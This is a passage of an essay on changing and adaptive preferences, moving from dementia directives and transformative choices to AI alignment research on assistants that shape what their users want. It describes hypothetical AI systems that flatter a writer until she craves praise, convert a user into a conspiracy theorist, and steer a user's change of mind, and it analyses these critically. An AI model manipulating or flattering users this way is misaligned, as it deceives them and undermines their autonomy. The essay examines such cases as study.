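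It is harder to say whether Margo has such a volition, because Firlik's description makes it obvious that painting pleases her but not whether she thinks it important. If she only enjoys it, Jaworska still has an argument for giving her the antibiotics, which is that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas Margo's interest in surviving is vital.

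Dworkin could reply that values formed during dementia aren't really the patient's own. On his behalf, Carter compares them to opinions that someone forms on a hallucinogenic drug and wouldn't want to be held to the next day. But she doesn't accept that a life has to follow one coherent plan. At 18, she was certain that her life would be incomplete without the chance of a career in music, but she gave up this belief after she noticed how bad her band was. She thinks a surrogate should consider Margo's current settled dispositions as well as her past decisions, and should overrule the directive if the treatment is painless and would save her life.

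Extrapolation doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on which Margo the helper starts with and how much of her illness he treats as a mistake to correct. If he made her remember more and think faster, he would in effect be curing her, and might bring back the woman who signed the directive. He would then be consulting the earlier Margo while claiming to consult the present one. If he instead kept her present tastes and added only the knowledge that she will die without antibiotics, she would presumably take them.

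### Becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, thinks healthy people face a similar problem. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The change is painless but irreversible. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

Some experiences teach people something they couldn't learn any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time is one of Paul's examples. Others change what people care about most. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul argues that having a first child often does too. A woman can babysit and read books about parenthood, but she can't know what it will be like to love her own child until she has one, and by then she may want different things.

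This is a problem for any method based on expected utility, including the 2003 formula. A woman considering having a child might know every probability and still have no utility to assign to being a mother. She could ask parents how satisfied they are, but Paul objects that if she relied only on their reports, she would no longer be choosing from her own point of view. The parents are also judging parenthood by the values it gave them, just as your friends who became vampires are judging that life by the values it gave them.

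Even if someone could fill in all the numbers, the numbers might not agree. Amina is 35 and loves her work on a research ship, which she would have to leave if she had a child. Suppose we know how she would score each life, from 0 to 10, at different ages.

| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Amina at 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Amina now | 5 | 8 |
| Amina at 50, if she has a child | 9 | 4 |
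| Amina at 50, if she doesn't | 3 | 8 |

At 50, Amina will prefer whichever life she has led, with or without a child, so the test of avoiding regret gives no answer. An adviser who had lived both lives wouldn't help either, since, as Sobel pointed out, living one can prevent someone from judging the other fairly. If the helper uses only her present scores, Amina should stay on the ship, but it seems arbitrary to ignore the person who will live with the result for decades.

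Paul suggests that Amina instead ask herself whether she wants to find out what being a mother is like and who she would become. She can answer this now, because it is about her present attitude to discovery and doesn't require her to imagine the experience. If she answers firmly, a helper has a definite volition to act on.

But discovery is only one of the things people care about. Amina might be very curious about motherhood and still think curiosity a poor reason to have a child. Most people don't know what losing a leg is like, and they wouldn't lose one to find out. Paul's question works best when everything else is roughly balanced, and Amina has no good way to tell whether it is, because she can't yet judge one of the two lives.

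### Weighing one self against another

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people should give some weight to what they wanted in the past and will want in the future, as well as to what they want now. He scores each possible life by taking a weighted average of the scores that the person's past, present and future selves in that life would give it.

If Amina gives equal weight to herself now and at 50, life with a child scores (5 + 9)/2 = 7 and life without one scores (8 + 8)/2 = 8, so she should stay on the ship. If she gives her present self only 20%, life with a child scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, and life without one still scores 8. Having a child also scores higher, by 7.6 to 6.8, if her 20-year-old self, who longed for a family, gets 20% and her present and 50-year-old selves get 40% each.

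Pettigrew gives some guidance about the weights. For example, he argues that we can owe something to past selves whose sacrifices benefit us now. If Amina worked nights at 20 to save for a family home, and has lived comfortably on the money ever since, perhaps she shouldn't ignore what she was saving for. But he doesn't think one set of weights is correct for everybody.

The method also needs Amina's present and future scores to be on a common scale. Doubling both scores she would give as a mother, to 18 and 8, wouldn't change any choice she made at 50, but it would raise the equally weighted score for having a child from 7 to 11.5. Pettigrew thinks we can compare the strength of one self's preferences with another's. If so, we need evidence other than her choices that a 9 at 50 means the same as a 9 now.

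His proposal is still better than picking one self without saying so. A helper has to state how much each Amina counts, and can see when the weights don't matter, as they wouldn't if every Amina preferred the ship. Dworkin in effect gives the earlier Margo all the weight, while Dresser gives most of it to the present one. But if Amina has no view about how far to defer to the woman she will be at 50, weighting doesn't reveal her volition, because choosing the weights would amount to choosing which life to lead.

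### The fox and the grapes

People's wants can also change because of what they can't have. In an old fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference people form by adjusting their wants to what is available. If someone with a ladder then offered to pick the grapes, the fox might say he doesn't want them.

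Adjusting one's wants can be sensible. A pianist who loses two fingers may deliberately turn to composing, and it would be odd to insist that she still really wants to give recitals. Elster distinguishes her from the fox by how the change happens. She chooses to cultivate a new want, while he loses his old one without noticing, because it was frustrating. There are also outward signs of the difference. The fox belittles the grapes he can't have, whereas the pianist comes to think more highly of composing. And if the grapes came within reach, the fox would probably want them again. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village, and learned that they prefer the village, won't usually change their mind just because a city flat becomes available.

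These signs are useful but not conclusive. The pianist may also start to say that she never much enjoyed performing, which could be sour grapes or something she has finally admitted to herself. A want does not always deserve less weight because of how it began, since nearly everyone's wants depend partly on what their upbringing made available. Whether the fox's indifference is genuine matters mainly when someone could help him reach the grapes. If they will always be too high, reviving his appetite would only make him miserable.

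The question of whose wants count matters a lot in work with people in poverty. Suppose that Sunita always eats last and gets the least food in her household, and says she wants it that way. A development worker might conclude that deprivation has distorted her wants, and that she would want more food if she could think for herself.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that this is disrespectful and often wrong. It treats deprived people as though they had no proper will, which makes it easy to justify overriding them. Sunita may be thinking clearly. If her husband would throw her out for eating first, then eating last is the best choice she has, and it doesn't show that she values her own health less than his. Someone who discounted her preference and pressed her to eat first could get her thrown out. Or she may believe that women need less food.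 Then she is more like Fred, and a conversation about nutrition might be enough.

Khader doesn't conclude that helpers should accept every such preference. She is concerned about preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. But she thinks outsiders should work with the people involved to understand what is going on and decide what to do, instead of diagnosing them from a distance.

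One way to do this is to improve Sunita's options and ask her again. If she eats properly at a communal kitchen where her husband can't object, her old habit was a response to her situation. If she still eats last when there is plenty of food and nobody will punish her, it is much harder to say that she secretly wants something else. A helper could still tell her that she is harming her health, but he would be appealing to what is good for her and could no longer claim to speak for her volition.

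## An AI assistant that changes what its user wants

Opening a communal kitchen changes Sunita's options but leaves her to decide what she wants. An AI assistant can influence what its user wants more directly, through what it tells her every day.

Suppose Hanna writes short stories and shows her drafts to an AI assistant. In January she wants to know what is wrong with them, because she hopes to sell one to a magazine. She gives each set of comments a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the developer keeps training the assistant on her ratings. When she is tired, she favours the kinder comments, so the comments gradually become kinder. By June she expects praise, finds criticism upsetting, and likes the assistant much better than she used to, though nobody at the company planned this.

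Hanna's wants were clear in January and are just as clear in June. Her volition may still not be well defined, because the assistant meant to find out what she wants has helped determine what she wants.

### How preference training treats a change of mind

Once developers have built a reward model from people's comparisons, they adjust the AI so that its outputs score higher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption that the people making the comparisons pick option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β U(*c*)), where U(*c*) is the option's expected utility to them and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

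The utility function in this formula doesn't change over time, so the formula can only treat a change of mind as an error. Suppose Hanna prefers critical comments to kind ones in 80% of her comparisons in January and in 20% in June. If the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from both months, each kind of comment wins half the time. The reward model then gives both kinds the same score, as if she had chosen at random, though she had a strong preference in both months.

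The developer could use only recent ratings, so that the assistant keeps up with Hanna. But if training counts her later ratings, it would also favour any comments that make her easier to please later. This problem would remain even if Hanna recorded every preference perfectly. Ratings also have other defects, since people often don't notice when someone swaps their choice, and usually can't report that two options are incomparable.

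### Letting the reward function change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation, and the reward for the same event can depend on θ. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

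In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it at +100. Nothing the AI does is best for both versions of Bob. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants it always to do so, even if he recovers.

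Hanna's case has the same structure. Suppose she originally scores criticism of a story at 4 and praise at 0, but receiving praise for a single story permanently changes her scores to 0 for criticism and 6 for praise. The assistant comments on two stories. We can judge the result by her initial preferences, using the original scores for both stories, by her current preferences, using the scores she has when she receives each comment, or by her final preferences, using the scores she ends up with for both.

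| What the assistant does | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises both stories | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Criticises, then praises | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Praises, then criticises | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Praises both stories | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Her initial and current preferences favour criticising both stories, while her final preferences favour praising both. With more stories, her current preferences also come to favour praise. Over *n* stories, they give constant criticism a total of 4*n* and constant praise a total of 6(*n* − 1), because she doesn't yet enjoy the first piece of praise. The totals are equal at three stories, and at four, praise totals 18 and criticism 16.

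The last two columns also assume that the changed Hanna's 6 is more than the original Hanna's 4, but the two may not share a scale, which was also the problem in Amina's case. Only the first column uses scores from one version of Hanna.

### What goes wrong with each standard

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of the four-story result. They consider people with two possible reward functions who can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it. If each moment is judged by the person's preferences at that moment, the change is optimal over a long enough period, no matter how much the person would originally have objected. Carroll and colleagues think this standard resembles the training of many recommender systems, because each click comes from the user as they are when they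 click.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives, as it did with two stories, but it can create others. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the website less later. A system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for the lost trust, so it shows the headline. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid such clickbait.

Judging by final preferences gives the AI even more freedom to influence people, because their original objections don't count. In Bob's case, converting him is optimal even if the AI acts only once. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to standard preference training for language models, in which people judge an answer after reading it. By then the answer may have swayed them through flattery, an authoritative tone or concealment.

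There is a reasonable case for hindsight, though. Suppose another writer, Jonas, starts out wanting only praise, and the assistant's criticism teaches him to value criticism. His table is the same as Hanna's with "praise" and "criticism" swapped, but most of us would trust his later judgement and distrust hers. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that Bob's numbers could fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. A rule based only on the scores and how they change therefore can't distinguish a good teacher from a flatterer.

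Serving a user's initial preferences can lock the user into them, although it looks safer because the AI seems to gain nothing by changing them. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him back. Asking him again periodically may not help, because as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

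An AI that follows this standard can even change people in ways they come to dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him until he becomes a poet. He dislikes being one, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

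Hanna could try to bind the assistant by telling it in January to ignore any later request for gentler comments. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. Unlike Margo, Alice can still run her own life, so Dworkin's argument would allow her to cancel the instruction. But he wasn't discussing cases where whoever receives the new instruction caused the change of mind. In one version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's health worries leaves her more satisfied than reminding her to eat well. Her change of mind is then weak evidence that she has reconsidered, because the assistant would have tried to cause it anyway.

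### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find faults in each. One is to choose a single reward function as the correct one and apply it throughout, and they put CEV in this category. They don't object if the chosen function leads to good behaviour, but somebody has to choose it, and in Derek's case an AI assistant that pursues it can still turn him into someone who no longer shares it.

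Their own, more cautious proposal requires an AI's plan to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve according to one reward function without making it worse according to another.

Suppose the original and the changed Hanna would both score getting no comments at 3 per story, or 6 in total. Criticising both stories is worth 0 to the changed Hanna, and praising both is worth 0 to the original one. Praising one and criticising the other is worth only 4 to the original. No fixed plan for commenting on either story passes, so the assistant stays silent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their rule will often be this conservative. Oddly, it also lets the changed Hanna veto honest criticism, although she will never exist unless the assistant praises the original one.

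If getting no comments is worth only 1 per story, criticising one story and praising the other passes easily, with totals of 4 and 6 against 2 for no comments. This plan leaves Hanna craving praise, but the rule allows it because the scores measure only how much she likes the comments, not whether she minds coming to crave praise. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't directly represent wants about one's own wants, which Frankfurt would have started with.

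They suspect that there is no definitive standard for the best action when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. This gives designers some reassurance, but a human friend rarely adjusts every remark to hundreds of someone's ratings, as an AI assistant could.

### Approval at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that an AI will inevitably influence what its users want, and that designers should control this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They make three assumptions about preferences:

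- Preferences have layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. In June, Hanna may want praise tonight and still want to become a better writer.
- Preferences change with age, circumstances, passing states such as hunger, and the choices people make.
- People construct preferences through interaction with other people, tools and questions, as Slovic argued about prices and bets.

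The model tracks the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs. All three depend on what the AI does and on how its designers arranged the interaction, for example whether Hanna rates comments immediately or the next day. The AI tries to increase the person's well-being, which includes more than satisfied preferences. It can't observe well-being directly, so it has to estimate it. It must also satisfy five constraints.

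A constraint called reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. Dissatisfaction is high if, looking back, they would prefer some readily available alternative. This would protect Jonas from an assistant that praised him for months and then taught him to value criticism, since he would wish it had been honest from the start.

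The constraint does much less for Hanna. Kanwal and Tran leave the measure of dissatisfaction open, so we use the simplest one, which is how far the plan falls short of the best plan by her final scores. If the assistant praises both stories, that plan is the best by her final scores, so her dissatisfaction is 12 − 12 = 0. If it criticises both, she never changes, and her dissatisfaction is 8 − 8 = 0. Either mixed plan changes her and leaves her with a dissatisfaction of 12 − 6 = 6. The constraint can therefore rule out only the mixed plans, and it allows both steady flattery and steady honesty however strict the limit is.

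Kanwal and Tran mention that the test could cover a period and not just the end. A period that included January would count the original Hanna's objections, while one that began in May wouldn't, and the constraint doesn't determine which period to use.

The word "reflective" also suggests more than the formula requires, since the formula uses Hanna's preferences at the end whether or not she has thought about them. If someone showed her how the comments had changed and why, she might be furious, and her approval would then fail an ordinary test of reflection. But she might instead shrug and say that she enjoys her evenings more now. As with Ida and the casino, the effects of a deep enough influence can last even after the person learns about it.

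### The other four constraints

The constraint against manipulation, called bounded influence, limits how far Hanna's preferences under the assistant can differ from what they would have been under some baseline, both in total over time and at any one moment. The baseline might be having no assistant or having a human writing tutor. If a tutor would have left her wanting criticism in June, a strict enough limit forbids the flattery, however much she now enjoys it.

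This is the best answer to the problem of manufactured approval because it doesn't rely on Hanna's final opinion. But it measures how much she changes, not whether the change is good for her. If the baseline is having no assistant, it would also restrict the criticism that helped Jonas. Using a good human tutor as the baseline would work better for Jonas, but the designer would then have to know what a good tutor would do. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have developed without the AI is a poor guide when that development involves addiction or violence.

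The formula also has a technical gap, because it compares average preferences under the two policies. If an assistant were equally likely to make Hanna crave praise or despise it, the two possibilities could cancel out and leave the average almost unchanged. A designer could avoid this by measuring the size of each possible change before averaging.

Another constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. If the assistant's flattery made Hanna crave praise while she still hoped to improve, that conflict would count against the assistant. But if the flattery also destroyed her ambition, the conflict would disappear. The constraint adds up conflict over the whole period, so the months of transition count, but a quick and thorough change might produce less total conflict than a slow and partial one.

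Epistemic integrity requires that the AI not increase, on average, the errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences. Ordinary flattery violates this constraint. If Hanna prefers praise because she now wrongly believes that her stories are ready for publication, the assistant has made her beliefs less accurate. The constraint covers only factual errors, so it applies less clearly if Hanna knows her stories are weak and has come to enjoy kind words.

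The remaining constraint, empowerment, applies when the AI is unsure what the person wants. The AI should then protect the person's ability to shape their own future, including what they might come to believe and want. If Hanna became unable to bear criticism, she would find it hard to take a writing class or work with an editor, so an assistant that is unsure what she wants should avoid causing that change.

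Together these constraints would probably stop the assistant in this story. Their strength depends on details that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open, including the baseline, the measures of change and the limits. Kanwal and Tran say that these decisions reflect moral commitments as well as facts. So the designer's judgement partly determines which version of Hanna the assistant serves.

### Following a role or a reason

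Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow standards appropriate to its social role instead of targeting preferences. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. An AI with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. In Hanna's case, a good writing tutor tells students what is wrong with their work, and this standard doesn't change when one student starts to prefer flattery.

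This is an advantage over her ratings. But a good assistant has to pay some attention to what its user wants, and people could reasonably disagree about whether Hanna's assistant should respect her request for gentler comments. An agreed standard would give the assistant an answer, but that answer would come from the people who negotiated the standard and might not match Hanna's volition either.

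*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes recording more about what people care about. It points out that a preference ordering shows what someone ranks higher but not why. Hanna's June ratings look the same whether she has decided to write purely for pleasure or has become afraid of criticism. Its "thick models of value" would represent the reasons behind a choice and separate lasting values from tastes, fads and addictions. Such a model could record in January that Hanna wants criticism because it will help her sell a story. If she later asked for praise but still wanted to sell a story, the assistant would have grounds to question the request.

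They also want these models to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse after further reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure. We need this distinction in Hanna's case, but stating it this way again raises the question of which Hanna does the reflecting. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

They also criticize describing values in ordinary language, as developers do when they write rules for how a model should behave. Their examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles. They object that such texts give no definite account of what a value is and depend on a language model to interpret them. When vague principles fail in new situations, developers have to keep patching them.

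Suppose a document of this kind told an assistant to act as its user would endorse on reflection. That would be clear enough for many requests, and better than telling the assistant to maximise thumbs up. But it would not specify whether Hanna should reflect as she was in January or as she is in June, or what someone should tell her first. A model would still have to act, so it would in effect choose these details itself.

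### Talking before rating

Another approach is to help people think before an AI learns their preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that holds a conversation with each user. The user explains their reaction to several examples of an AI's behaviour. A language model then guesses which features mattered to them and suggests others they might consider. The user responds and can revise their earlier explanations if their view has changed. The language model uses the whole conversation to predict how the user would judge new examples.

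In one study, 21 people decided whether a computer-controlled character was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples in orchards with different owners. In the other, nine people chose whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Each person labelled 50 scenarios after their conversation. The comparison system used people's explanations of examples but didn't have a reflective conversation with them.

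| | With reflective conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Self-driving car (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

The percentages show how accurately each system predicted people's labels. The apple study adjusts for one label being more common than the other. The difference was clearly significant in the apple study (p = .002) but borderline in the smaller car study (p = .05). In the car study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels did better than the conversational system, reaching 79%, but it needed five times as many examples.

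For Hanna, the more important finding is that the conversations changed some people's minds. Seven of the 21 people in the apple study revised their explanations. In interviews, several said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection is valuable, and it may be. But people labelled the scenarios only after hearing the suggestions, so the system might have influenced the judgements it was predicting. Some of its advantage could come from people applying ideas it had given them. A fairer test would also ask them to label some scenarios beforehand and some again weeks later, to see whether the new judgements last.

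A conversation in January would still help Hanna, because it would record her reasons before the assistant had much chance to influence her. A conversation in June would be riskier, particularly if the same assistant suggested the reasons.

### A limit that approval can't move

*Position*, which proposed the fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, explains why people's approval is a poor guide to these qualities. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to rate answers that agree with them above answers that correct them. The proposal therefore makes competence the aim, treats the other three as limits on how the AI may pursue it, and allows the AI to refuse when no answer would stay within those limits.

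The definition of honesty rules out most flattery. An AI must not win approval by giving answers that are false or misleading by its own estimates, or by strategically leaving things out. It may choose a tactful emphasis or raise problems one at a time, as an honest doctor might. So Hanna's assistant could begin with what works in a story, but it couldn't call a weak ending strong, whatever she had come to want.

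The same limit applies to lies that would benefit her. Suppose false encouragement would keep Hanna writing every day until she sold a story. An AI trained only to produce good results would learn to lie to her, just as one trained only on approval would. *Position* forbids both flattery and well-meant deception, which it treats as the same fault with different motives.

This protects Hanna without anyone having to work out her volition, but it doesn't fully settle how the assistant should help her. Competent help serves the user's goal, and the proposal lets the user choose that goal. If Hanna still hopes to sell a story, a competent assistant should press her about the ending. If she now writes only to enjoy her evenings, it can answer honestly when she asks about the ending and otherwise leave it alone. To tell which kind of help she needs, the assistant has to know whether she gave up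 on the magazine independently or because of its own praise, and even then someone must decide how much that matters.
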